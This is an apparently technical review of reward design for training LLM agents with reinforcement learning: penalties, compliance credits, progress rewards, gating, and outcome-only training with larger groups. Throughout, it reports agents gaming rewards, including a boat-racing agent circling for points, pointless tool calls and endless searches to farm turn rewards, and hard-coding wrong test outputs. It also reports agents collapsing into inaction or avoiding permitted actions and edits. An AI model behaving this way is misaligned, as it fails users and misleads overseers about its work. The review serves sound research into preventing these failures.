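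Li and Shi produced this collapse with a 30-billion-parameter model that wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. When they penalised rejected steps and removed every other reward, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. When they added a credit alongside the penalty, one run recovered to full success and two still collapsed. With rewards and no penalty, no run collapsed. Rejected steps are often a normal part of searching for a proof, so penalising them discourages useful work in a way that a rule against deleting files would not.

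An outcome reward does not always prevent the collapse. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied models that earn 1 for a right answer, lose $\lambda$ for a wrong one and get 0 for declining to answer. To maximise its expected score, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 80 per cent if $\lambda$ is 4. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average.

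In all three runs, the median probability of answering an easy question fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. The model still got 94 to 97 per cent of easy questions right when forced to respond. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. The losses on hard questions had made it decline questions in general.

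Recovery from this state is slow. If a model acts with probability $a$, the update to that choice is proportional to $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when $a$ is one half and about 0.001 when $a$ is 0.001. Many training recipes also penalise distance from the starting model, but the pull back towards that model shrinks by the same factor. A 7-billion-parameter model stayed silent for roughly 6,000 updates before it began answering again.

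GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make recovery from inaction harder still. In a group where seven attempts do nothing and one acts, the active attempt gets +2.65 if its reward is above zero and −2.65 if it is below, regardless of the reward's size. As Che and colleagues show, acting then becomes more likely only if it earns a reward above zero more than half the time. Suppose 40 per cent of an agent's active attempts earn 1 and the rest lose 0.1. Acting is worth 0.34 on average, yet the updates push the agent towards doing nothing.

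### Credit for complying

A penalty alone gives the same score to an agent that follows the rules and one that does nothing. Take a refund task that all eight attempts fail. Four skip the identity check, two complete it and then fail for another reason, and two do nothing. Let the penalty and the credit be the same size and, for simplicity, apply to the whole attempt. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

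| Attempt | Penalty only | Penalty and credit |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the check | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| Completes the check | +1.00 | +1.51 |
| Does nothing | +1.00 | +0.30 |

With only the penalty, the update reinforces inaction as strongly as compliance. With the credit added, compliance earns more reward than inaction, even before any attempt has solved the task.

In an ablation with five runs per version, removing the credit slowed learning and made it less stable. The full version also included a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour and gradually withdrew the process reward once the agent complied consistently. Only this version combined high success with almost no violations in every run. On the file-handling tasks, keeping the process reward for too long led the agent to keep performing compliant actions the task did not need.

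OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while it worked. The model was rewarded for not reverting the user's edits, because earlier models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered them. An agent that does nothing would also earn this reward, so it needs to be paired with a separate reward for completing the task. Destructive actions are one way agents exceed their instructions. OpenAI later found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

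### When the agent never complies

A credit has no effect if the agent never performs the action that earns it. Li and Shi built a task in which an agent must read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skips either step, the system reports a successful write but changes nothing. Their 4-billion-parameter model never read the access file, even when its instructions contained the rule. Every method based only on rewards ended with a success rate of zero. After they added a single demonstration, the model succeeded on all held-out versions of the task.

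The target must also be hard to game, which is the paper's reason for preferring fixed rules to a model's judgement. In a simulated consumer-service task with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it compared a rule engine with a copy of the model that judged its own compliance. The judge caught every violation, but about 6 per cent of the actions it flagged were not violations. Training with the judge left 0.94 violations per attempt and no successes, whereas training with the rule engine reduced violations to 0.38 and raised success to 33 per cent. That success rate had a standard deviation of 0.47 across the three runs, so one run probably solved nearly everything and the other two almost nothing. This is weak evidence that the rule engine improves success, although the judge clearly failed.

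Even a rule that can be checked exactly can harm training. On airline tasks in the style of τ-bench, general rules such as confirming before a risky call made a 4-billion-parameter model stop making risky calls, and training collapsed within a few updates. These rules largely followed the first design rule, since they were verifiable and had little to do with the score. Rules drawn from the airline's policy avoided the collapse but did not beat the outcome reward on average. In one comparison, average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the policy rules. Policy rules can be used to detect forbidden changes, but not to work out which permitted changes the customer wants.

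### Composer's clarifying questions

An agent can also retreat into activity that looks responsible. Cursor's Composer had already learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and Jackson and colleagues describe a subtler case from the same training on real use.

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A bad edit could lower the reward, but Composer could not be penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question.

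Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one loses 1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40 per cent chance of being good has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking is better. Asking is sometimes the right decision, because the answer may make the next edit much more likely to succeed. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a question that only postpones the work earns the same 0 as a useful one, and the user has to spend time answering either.

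Because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to defer never reversed. Without a change, Composer would have edited code far less often. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour. Cursor doesn't explain the quirk or the change, so it isn't clear whether it began penalising questions, increased the reward for edits or did something else.

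Charging for questions has an obvious drawback. *CAPO* (2026), a method for improving agents' instructions, includes a comparison in which the agent itself trains on a reward with the term

$$-\lambda(h - h_0)$$

where $h$ is the rate at which it hands requests to a human and $h_0$ is a target rate. With a fixed $\lambda$, the target has no effect under GRPO, because it is the same for every attempt in the group. Every request to a human then costs the same, including the necessary ones. An agent trained this way could learn to guess when it should ask.

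*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) instead rewards well-aimed requests for help, and prevents an agent that never asks from earning a high reward. Training on database queries also improved the quality of requests for help on software tasks, and training on software tasks did the same for database queries. This kind of reward requires tasks with known gaps in the instructions, so that a program can check whether a question addressed one, but real user requests rarely come with a list of what is missing.

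### A penalty that left the agent working

A penalty does not always need a matching credit. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on tasks where breaking a rule gets more real work done. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs using its own capacity and a limited allowance of requests to an outside service. The allowance is not enforced, so the agent can complete more jobs by exceeding it. In the penalised version, the reward drops by 1 if the attempt contains any violation.

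Shen then tested each model on pairs of tasks that differed only in how many requests the agent was allowed to make:

| | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict allowance: attempts with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Strict allowance: share of work done | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Larger allowance: share of work done | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Larger allowance: attempts that lawfully used the extra requests | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

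The penalised model did less work than the unpenalised one under the strict allowance, as it should, because much of the unpenalised model's extra work consisted of forbidden requests. When the allowance grew, the penalised model used the extra requests in nearly every attempt, so it had learned to adjust to the allowance rather than to be cautious in general.

All three versions of the model reached the minimum goal in every attempt, so useful work reliably earned reward that an agent would have lost by doing nothing. On TerminalBench, the model usually failed, so an agent had far less reward to lose by stopping. The penalty in Shen's experiment was also large enough to matter, but it applies only once per attempt, so an agent that has already broken a rule can break it again without further penalty.

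The penalised model kept some of this caution on new tasks. On 32 tasks in which a manager changed the evidence or approval needed before release, it finished without a violation in 89.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 53.1 per cent for the model trained on task reward alone. Adding the penalty after the model had learned to break rules was less effective, removing only some of the violations.

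### Telling compliance from avoidance

A falling violation rate can hide a drop in useful work. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used a program compiled from a written policy to sort an agent's own attempts into compliant successes and violations. Training then made the compliant attempts more likely relative to the violating ones, without computing a numerical reward. The tests came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the text an agent's tools return.

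The share of attempts with a violation fell from 37.2 to 10.3 per cent, while the share of tasks completed rose from 35.5 to 39.9 per cent. But the agent also avoided some permitted actions. Permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts. In one run, success on travel tasks that required the agent to change something fell from 64.3 per cent to zero. The average completion rate did not show this loss because the agent had improved on other tasks.

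After a related version of the training, the agent changed no records in 60 simulated conversations on τ²-bench's airline tasks. It still passed 31.7 per cent of its attempts, presumably because the correct response to some requests is to change nothing. The untrained model had passed 21.7 per cent, and the model had passed 40.0 per cent before this last stage of training. A developer who compared only the untrained and final models would have seen a higher success rate and no violations, even though the agent no longer cancelled bookings.

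Yu traces much of the avoidance to the training examples. If an agent sees a tool only in situations where it is forbidden, it can satisfy the training signal by never using it, so the examples also need permitted uses. Even these did not always prevent avoidance, as the agent stopped adding calendar events although its collected attempts contained 25 legitimate uses.

Another remedy is to penalize attempts that stop after too few tool calls, as Poolside and *Long-MDR* do, but an agent can avoid that penalty by making pointless calls. It is harder to earn credit for a required action with pointless calls, provided the rule engine gives that credit only once and only when the task calls for the action.

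Monitoring needs to be equally specific. Cursor spotted Composer's retreat because it tracked how often the model edited code, but a total can miss when a model avoids one particular action. Yu compared the agent in 41 matched situations, each with a permitted and a forbidden version of an action. After training, the agent carried out none of the forbidden versions, down from 56.1 per cent, and 24.4 per cent of the permitted ones, up from 19.5 per cent. But all the permitted actions it took were payments or emails. It never booked a hotel or created a calendar event, even when the policy allowed it.

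## Rewards for progress within a trajectory

Developers can also reward an agent for getting closer to a solution, for instance when another test passes, a search finds a useful page or a proof has one fewer goal left. Such rewards are the main alternative to penalties, and agents have long found ways to exploit them. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

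### Closing goals in a proof

Theorem proving offers an unusually clear measure of progress because the proof assistant Lean checks every step and reports how many goals remain. Li and Shi trained models on algebra problems from miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in formal languages. The agent received a reward for a complete proof and a credit for each step that reduced the number of remaining goals. A failed attempt that closed two goals therefore scored higher than one that closed none.

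They ran each main setting five times and counted the training iterations until the model solved 90 per cent of a fixed test set:

| Model and reward | Iterations to 90% | Runs that broke down |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, complete proofs only | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 4 billion, with progress credit | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 billion, complete proofs only | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30 billion, complete proofs only, slower optimiser | 19.2 | 0 of 5 |
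| 30 billion, with progress credit | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |

The averages exclude runs that broke down, so the 8.5 is based on only two runs and makes the reward for complete proofs look better than it was. The credit made training faster and more reliable but did not produce a better final model, since nearly every run that did not break down ended at or close to 100 per cent.

In an earlier pilot with one run per setting, the progress credit seemed to make training 2.4 times as fast, but the advantage reversed when Li and Shi reran the same configuration. Over five runs at the smaller size, the credit made training about 1.6 times as fast.

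Li and Shi call their credit a potential, but the agent keeps it even if the proof fails, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply. If the scheme doesn't deduct credit for new goals, a proof that splits one goal into three and closes them all earns more than one that closes it directly. This did no visible harm here, probably because closing goals is also how an agent finishes a proof. Gradually withdrawing the credit, which Li and Shi recommend for rewards that only encourage good habits, brought no benefit.

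### Whether attempts get far enough to differ

Partial credit can change the update only if some attempts in a group make more progress than others. Li and Shi call this condition reachability, and their software-repair tasks did not meet it. The obvious way to measure progress on a bug is by the share of broken tests that pass after the agent's edits. In two thirds of the 48 tasks they examined, the bug broke only one test, so this measure was the same as the final verdict. On the remaining tasks, none of a 30-billion-parameter model's 156 attempts got any of the broken tests to pass, so every attempt would have earned zero credit.

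A developer can check for this before training by sampling a few attempts from the starting model and measuring how much their progress scores vary. On tasks of four file operations in a row, which the starting model completed about 8 per cent of the time, the scores varied a good deal. With a reward for the final result only, 65 per cent of training iterations produced no update because every attempt failed and received the same reward. DAPO, which keeps sampling until it finds groups with mixed results, reduced this to 54 per cent but required 5.6 times as many attempts. The progress credit reduced it to 8 per cent with no extra attempts.

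Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, found a related pattern in code generation. Their method collects attempts of up to three programs each, cuts them off after each turn, and trains the model to write only the next program. They grouped the test problems by how often a reference model had produced a correct program somewhere in an attempt:

| Attempts containing a correct program | Solved before | Solved after |
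|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 25–50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| 50–75% | 52.2% | 68.5% |
| Over 75% | 87.4% | 92.6% |

The model improved most on problems that the reference model had solved sometimes but not usually. The easiest problems left little room for improvement, and training on the hardest ones seldom included a correct program to learn from. This supports Li and Shi's argument only indirectly, because the problems are grouped by full solutions rather than partial progress.

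Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) report a larger effect on software repair in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 90 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks, and tested it on 25 others. The untrained model scored 4 per cent, the model rewarded only for passing the full test suite scored 4.2 per cent, and the model rewarded in proportion to the share of tests passed scored 22 per cent.

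These figures appear as success rates in the results table, but according to the description of the experiments, SWE-Gym results are the share of tests passed. If so, the second model improved on the same quantity its reward measured, and it may have fixed far fewer than 22 per cent of the bugs. The untrained model's 4 per cent would also mean that some attempts passed some tests, so this setting would have met the condition that Li and Shi's tasks did not meet.

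### Crediting the turn that made progress

A developer can add progress rewards to the final score or attach each one to the turn that earned it. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, first published in 2025) compared these options for agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions.

In their simplest experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model makes one search and then answers. A correct answer earns 1. The agent can also earn 0.2 for a search that runs, 0.5 if the results contain the answer, and 0.2 for correct format. On held-out questions, the results were:

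| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 15.6% |
| GRPO, final reward only | 0% |
| GRPO, all rewards added together | 33.5% |
| GRPO, search rewarded separately | 50.1% |

The model trained on the final reward alone stopped searching, so its 0 per cent reflects a failed training run more than the usual effect of a sparse reward. Comparing the last two rows is more informative because both runs used the same kinds of reward but differed in how the algorithm assigned credit.

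For an attempt of $K$ turns, Wei and colleagues give turn $k$ the advantage

$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{\,l-k}A^I_l + \alpha^{\,K-k}A^O$$

where $A^I_l$ compares the intermediate reward at turn $l$ with alternatives sampled from the same point, $A^O$ compares final rewards, and $\alpha$ sets how much later results count. Suppose a search finds the right page, for an intermediate advantage of +1, but the agent misreads it and the final advantage is −0.5. With $\alpha$ = 1, the search turn gets +0.5 and the answer −0.5. If the algorithm adds the rewards first, both turns get the same value, and either the good search loses credit or the misreading gains some.

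This method quickly becomes impractical for longer tasks, because it must sample alternatives from every point an attempt reaches. With eight samples at each turn, two turns require 8 trajectories, four require 512, and ten require about 134 million. Every attempt must also have the same number of turns.

PPO avoids this branching because its critic estimates the value of each point. Wei and colleagues therefore used it for searches of up to four turns, and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, judged each turn. Averaged over seven question sets, accuracy was 43.2 per cent with only a final reward and 44.7 per cent with rewards at each turn. The rate of correct formatting also rose, from 89.5 to 99.9 per cent, so part of the 1.5-point gain may have come from answers the grader could now read.

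They also tested a small vision model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and rewards at each turn again gave the highest success rate. But each puzzle had only one box, so the reward for placing a box arrived only when the puzzle was solved. The benefit must have come from something else, such as rewarding correct format at each turn or penalizing each step before the solution.

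### The same reward under different algorithms

The benefit of intermediate rewards also depends on the training algorithm. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and with RLOO in TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games, and varied how often the model received rewards. RLOO has no critic and compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. Before this training, the model won 29 per cent of games.

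| Average steps per reward | Won after PPO | Won after RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (final result only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

Under PPO, rewards about every three steps erased all the benefit of training, while rewards at nearly every step gave the best result in the table. RLOO did equally well with either frequency. Wang and Ammanabrolu suggest that badly designed intermediate rewards can add noise, but this doesn't explain why the same rewards helped RLOO. They report only one figure for each combination of algorithm and reward frequency, with no measure of variation. Given the reversal in Li and Shi's pilot, the dip to 29 per cent under PPO needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

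Wei and colleagues' search results also differ by algorithm. Under GRPO, accuracy was 41.4 per cent with intermediate rewards added to the final score and 35.1 per cent with the final score alone. Under PPO, the two were nearly equal, at 42.9 and 43.2 per cent. The figures for the combined rewards come from an earlier study, so differences in set-up may explain part of the pattern. PPO's critic may also already separate useful turns from useless ones, which would leave less for intermediate rewards to add.

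### Partly correct programs and pointless calls

A reward for partial progress can make a near miss too attractive. Suppose two of eight attempts at the date-parser task pass every hidden test, three pass 80 per cent and three pass none. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Attempt | Pass or fail | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | +1.73 | +1.04 |
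| Passes 80% | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Passes none | −0.58 | −1.27 |

When the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the update makes near misses more likely, although none of them fixed the bug. This reward can also discourage a necessary risk. Suppose a program passes 80 per cent of its tests, and a rewrite has a 60 per cent chance of passing all of them and otherwise passes none. The rewrite earns 0.6 on average and the existing program earns 0.8, so the agent should leave the program alone. With a pass-or-fail reward, the agent should rewrite it, because the existing program would earn nothing.

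Chen and colleagues also reward each program by the share of hidden tests it passes, which creates the same incentive to keep producing partly correct programs. Another problem is that incorrect tests can mislead models about their progress. At each turn, the model sees one public test that its program fails. When Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, models often changed correct programs to match the wrong outputs.

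Training increased the number of such changes for Qwen3 8B from 229 to 855, as counted by GPT-5. About half of the 855 hard-coded the wrong answer. Adding examples with false tests to the training data reduced the count to 85 but slightly lowered the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems.

A reward for valid tool calls is easier to exploit, because a call can be valid and useless. Suppose a failure scores −1 and each valid call adds 0.1, up to a total bonus of 1. A failed attempt with ten pointless calls then scores 0, while an honest attempt that fails after three useful calls scores −0.7. In a group with one of the former and seven of the latter, the attempt with pointless calls gets an advantage of +2.65 and the honest ones get −0.38 each.

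The agent maximizes its expected reward by making a real attempt and adding pointless calls. If success earns 1 before the bonus, an agent with a 10 per cent chance of success averages −0.5 when it makes three calls and +0.2 when it adds seven pointless ones. If the developer capped the total reward instead of the bonus, a failed attempt with 20 pointless calls would earn 1, the most that any success can earn.

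In Wei and colleagues' experiments, training on each turn as a separate example often led to high intermediate rewards but poor answers. Accuracy was 33.5 per cent when each turn was scored by the final reward alone and 29.3 per cent when turns had their own rewards, compared with 44.7 per cent when PPO trained on whole trajectories. COBALT also trains on one turn at a time, but its models improved, probably because each turn produces a complete program that is scored on the same hidden tests as the final answer. A search turn, by contrast, is rewarded for something that only sometimes leads to a correct answer.

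COBALT also assumes that mistakes are easy to undo. The model can write a correct program on the next turn whatever it wrote before, so the best choice now rarely depends on later turns. That assumption would fail for an agent that can delete a customer's records, and it holds less well for one that edits a large repository over 100 turns.

### Paying only if the agent submits a change

One safeguard is to withhold intermediate rewards unless the attempt meets a condition. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li et al., 2025) tested this on a 3-billion-parameter coding agent with 15 turns per attempt. The final reward was 10 for a working patch, 0 for a wrong one, −1 for an empty one and −2 for no submission. Each turn could also earn up to 0.4, with 0.1 for correct format, 0.1 for a tool call that ran and up to 0.2 for the choice of tool.

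If the training system adds these up, 15 valid calls with no submission earn 6 − 2 = 4, while a wrong patch submitted on the fifth turn earns 2. The agent learned to repeat the text-search command grep until it ran out of turns. Its total reward rose throughout training, but the share of attempts that ended in a submission fell from 47.6 to 1.4 per cent.

With gating, Sun and colleagues paid the turn rewards only if the agent submitted a non-empty patch. An attempt that searched for 15 turns now scored −2. On SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

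| | Before training | Ungated, 100 updates | Gated, 75 updates | Gated, 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 47.6% | 1.4% | 93.8% | 80.6% |
| Submitted after changing the code | 19.6% | 0.2% | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Solved | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The gate prevented the collapse, but the agent solved no more tasks than before. Even at the peak, the agent submitted without changing the code in about 71 per cent of attempts. It had mostly learned to finish, which the difference between −1 and −2 would encourage even without rewards for individual turns.

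An agent can also game a gate to some extent. Under these rules, a wrong patch earns 2 if the agent submits it on the fifth turn and 6 on the fifteenth, so the agent gains by making valid but useless calls first. A working patch on the fifth turn earns 12, but an agent that solves one task in 500 is unlikely to earn that.

Sun and colleagues compared stricter and looser gates for the turn rewards. With no gate, submissions and code changes both fell to zero after 75 updates. When only a working patch unlocked the rewards, training was stable, but submissions and code changes increased more slowly than when a submission was enough. So few patches worked that the strictest gate almost never unlocked the turn rewards.

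On easier tasks, rewarding progress only when the whole task succeeds can work well. Li and Shi compared rewards for theorem proving and got the most consistent results by rewarding closed goals only if the proof eventually succeeded. But rewarding any valid step, which an agent could easily exploit, also avoided collapse, so these problems were not a severe test of whether agents would game the reward.

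### Using progress only to rank failures

Another safeguard gives every success the same reward and uses the progress score only to separate failures from each other:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the attempt succeeds} \\ c\,\Phi & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Phi$ is a progress score from 0 to 1 and $c$ is less than 1, so no failure can score as high as a success. A successful agent gains nothing from extra calls or a longer route.

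The size of $c$ still matters. In the date-parser group with three near misses, $c$ = 0.2 gives the successes +1.71, the near misses −0.37 and the attempts that pass no tests −0.77. The update discourages the near misses, but less than the attempts that pass no tests. Once $c$ exceeds 0.5, the near misses score above the group's average and the update reinforces them again. CrossEnv's partial credit goes up to 0.85, which is high enough for this to happen.

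When every attempt at a task fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels $c$, just as it cancels the size of a penalty. The model can therefore learn from the progress score on tasks it cannot yet solve, but any flaw in the score also has its full effect on those tasks. For example, if $\Phi$ counted valid calls, the agent would still learn to make pointless calls on its hardest tasks, even if $c$ were small.

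Li and Shi describe a related method, VeriGate, which uses scores for individual steps only when the verifier's rewards do not distinguish between the attempts. It has the same strength and weakness when every attempt in a group fails.

For search agents, a good progress score needs a record of what the agent should have found. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from a team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, builds questions from chains of linked wiki pages and stores the evidence linking each page to the next. A trainer could use such a record to rank a failed attempt that found four of a chain's five pages above one that found none. If each page counted only once, repeating a search would not improve an attempt's rank.

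### Exact rules and learned judges

A program can count the goals in a proof, but deciding whether a search was sensible takes judgment. Developers often use another language model for this, and the results vary widely.

Wang and Ammanabrolu had models write test suites for the SWE-Gym tasks and used those to score the agent's code. The agent reached 7.2 per cent with tests from CodeRM-8B, a model trained to write them, 9.3 per cent with tests from GPT-4.1, and 22 per cent with the real tests. If these figures are shares of real tests passed, the comparison favours the real tests, because they were used both to reward the agent and to measure its results.

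In Li and Shi's airline tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model judged its own conduct. It was better at identifying failed attempts afterwards than rules drawn from the airline's policy, with an F1 score of 0.63 against 0.23. F1 combines the share of failures a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The same judge did not help as a training reward, and the agent's average reward fell from 0.01 to zero.

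Li and Shi attribute the judge's failure to false alarms, not to the judge changing along with the agent it was judging. In their consumer-service task, a frozen copy of the model failed as a judge in the same way. The judge also missed anything that required keeping track of earlier steps, such as whether the agent had read a file before overwriting it. Neither giving it the rules nor making it larger helped, but a program can check the log to see whether the file was read first.

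Wei and colleagues had more success with a judge, but their judge had 120 billion parameters and the agent it scored had 7 billion. They still used exact matching to check the final answer, so the agent could not get a wrong answer marked correct by fooling the judge. Their agent averaged 44.7 per cent, compared with 37.3 per cent for a method that rewards each search for the new information it finds and 39.3 per cent for one with a specially trained reward model. The systems also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of the judge alone.

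Even exact rules can reward unhelpful actions. The checks in Sun and colleagues' ungated run were all precise, but the agent satisfied them with useless searches.

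## Training on outcomes alone with more attempts per task

A progress reward needs a measure of progress, and the agent may learn to satisfy the measure without solving the task. In September 2026, Pu and colleagues argued that developers mostly need progress rewards because they sample too few attempts. If a few attempts at a hard task succeed, the model can learn from the final results alone. Their method, CANOPY, samples 32 attempts per task and rewards only complete success. It is also designed to keep the model's behaviour from narrowing as it repeats the same tasks.

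### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ attempts succeed with probability $p^n$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the group contains both outcomes is therefore

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
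| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

For a task that the model solves one time in 20, going from 8 to 32 attempts raises the chance of a useful group, one with both successes and failures, from 34 to 81 per cent. The chances are the same for a task that the model solves 19 times in 20, so useful groups become scarce again once the model has mastered most tasks.

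To choose the group size, Pu and colleagues first estimate the untrained model's success rate on the hardest tasks. When $p$ is small, $p^n$ is negligible, and reaching a target chance $\tau$ takes about

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. For an 80 per cent chance, that is 32 attempts at a success rate of 5 per cent and about 160 at 1 per cent.

Splitting a fixed number of attempts into smaller groups can produce more mixed groups, meaning groups with both successes and failures. At a 5 per cent success rate, 32 attempts produce 1.6 successes on average, however they are grouped. One group of 32 gives 0.81 mixed groups on average, while four groups of eight give 1.35. But a larger mixed group is less likely to depend on a single lucky attempt, since 40 per cent of mixed groups of 32 contain just one success, compared with 83 per cent of mixed groups of eight.

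### Keeping the model from narrowing

AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, and CANOPY attempts all of them before each of its 90 updates. Pu and colleagues argue that this much repetition can make a model settle on a few successful patterns and stop exploring, which they call policy drift.

Many trainers split a batch of attempts into several updates, so the later updates use attempts by a slightly older version of the model. CANOPY makes one update from each batch of 2,880 attempts and then discards the batch. It also averages the loss over all the tokens the model wrote, which preserves the credit for long successful attempts.

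A KL anchor, a small penalty for moving away from the base model, keeps the model's next-token choices varied, as measured by entropy. Runs with and without the anchor learned at nearly the same rate until about update 70. Then the unanchored model's entropy fell to 0.038, and its score on development tasks levelled off at 81.6 per cent. The anchored model ended with an entropy of 0.217 and a score of 87.3 per cent.

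In maths experiments, *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that combining such an anchor with a bonus for varied output helped on easy problems but destabilised training on hard ones. CANOPY's run probably resembled the easy case for most of its length, because groups with no successful attempts disappeared within about ten updates and the success rate on training tasks eventually passed 99 per cent.

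### Results on AppWorld

CANOPY trained Qwen3-14B without example solutions or rewards for intermediate steps. In February 2026 the model reached the top of the AppWorld leaderboard, completing 86.9 per cent of tasks on the normal test set and 67.6 per cent on the challenge set, which includes applications absent from training. These scores come from one attempt per task, with a limit of 100 turns instead of the 50 allowed in training. Averages over four attempts per task were slightly lower, at 83.2 and 66.1 per cent. Before this training, the model averaged 32.4 and 19.7 per cent with the same 100-turn limit.

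Training seems to have done more than make the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. Given four tries, the base model solved 58.9 per cent of the normal tasks at least once, well below the trained model's average on a single try. Four tries is a small number, but *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents, including agents trained with outcome-only GRPO, kept their lead over their base models as the number of tries increased.

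Pu and colleagues then changed one setting at a time and retrained the model. The scores below are averages over four attempts per normal test task, with the smaller training allowance:

| Version | Tasks completed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5% | |
| Reward for the share of tests passed | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Loss averaged within each attempt first | 74.1% | −5.4 |
| Hardest training tasks removed | 73.5% | −6.0 |
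| No anchor to the base model | 72.5% | −7.0 |
| 8 attempts per task | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Two updates from each batch | 62.1% | −17.4 |

Each row comes from one training run. Retesting the same model would move these averages by about half a point, but the variation between training runs is unknown and could be much larger. Pu and colleagues therefore treat the 1.8-point loss from partial credit as suggestive.

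The two largest losses also have more than one possible cause. Making two updates from each batch means learning from slightly old attempts, but it also doubles the number of updates and halves the data used for each. The run with groups of eight used a quarter as many attempts in total, so its 16.4-point loss may come from smaller groups, less training data, or both. Pu and colleagues call a comparison using equal amounts of computing the most important remaining check on their main claim.

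Cheng and colleagues made that kind of comparison for maths problems answered in a single response, varying the attempts per problem, problems per update and number of updates while holding the total number of attempts fixed. When the total was small, few attempts per problem worked best because that left room for more updates. As the total grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off, at 512 for problems the base model solved 30 to 60 per cent of the time. For problems it solved at most about 6 per cent of the time, the best number levelled off earlier, because making very many attempts per problem used too many on problems that stayed unsolved. This supports making more attempts per problem when the total is large, but not the idea that the hardest problems always need the most attempts.

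### Partial credit for the right turn

CANOPY's partial-credit run shows that the model did not need partial credit when it had 32 attempts per task. Pu and colleagues claim that partial credit merely compensates for too few attempts. Supporting that claim would also require a partial-credit run with eight attempts per task, to measure how much partial credit helps when many more groups contain no success.

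They also gave partial credit to the attempt as a whole. *ProCredit* compares this with crediting the turn that made the progress. Ma and colleagues reran AppWorld's checks after every turn during training and rewarded any increase in the share that passed. The table gives results on the normal test set, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
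|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final result only | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, final progress added | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Best outcome-only method | 67.5% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
| Progress credited to each turn | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

Adding progress to the total score gave no consistent benefit, which agrees with CANOPY's small ablation. Crediting individual turns gave the highest average at every model size, but its lead over the best outcome-only method shrank from 4.1 points to 0.2. The benefit may be largest for small models because they fail more often, although the best outcome-only scores at the two smaller sizes varied by about five points between runs.

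### Software repair with a penalty for missing patches

Pu and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair software. Its average success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3 to 47.9 per cent, and to 50.2 per cent with a larger allowance at test time. They excluded training tasks from all repositories in the benchmark, so the model did not improve by practising on the same codebases.

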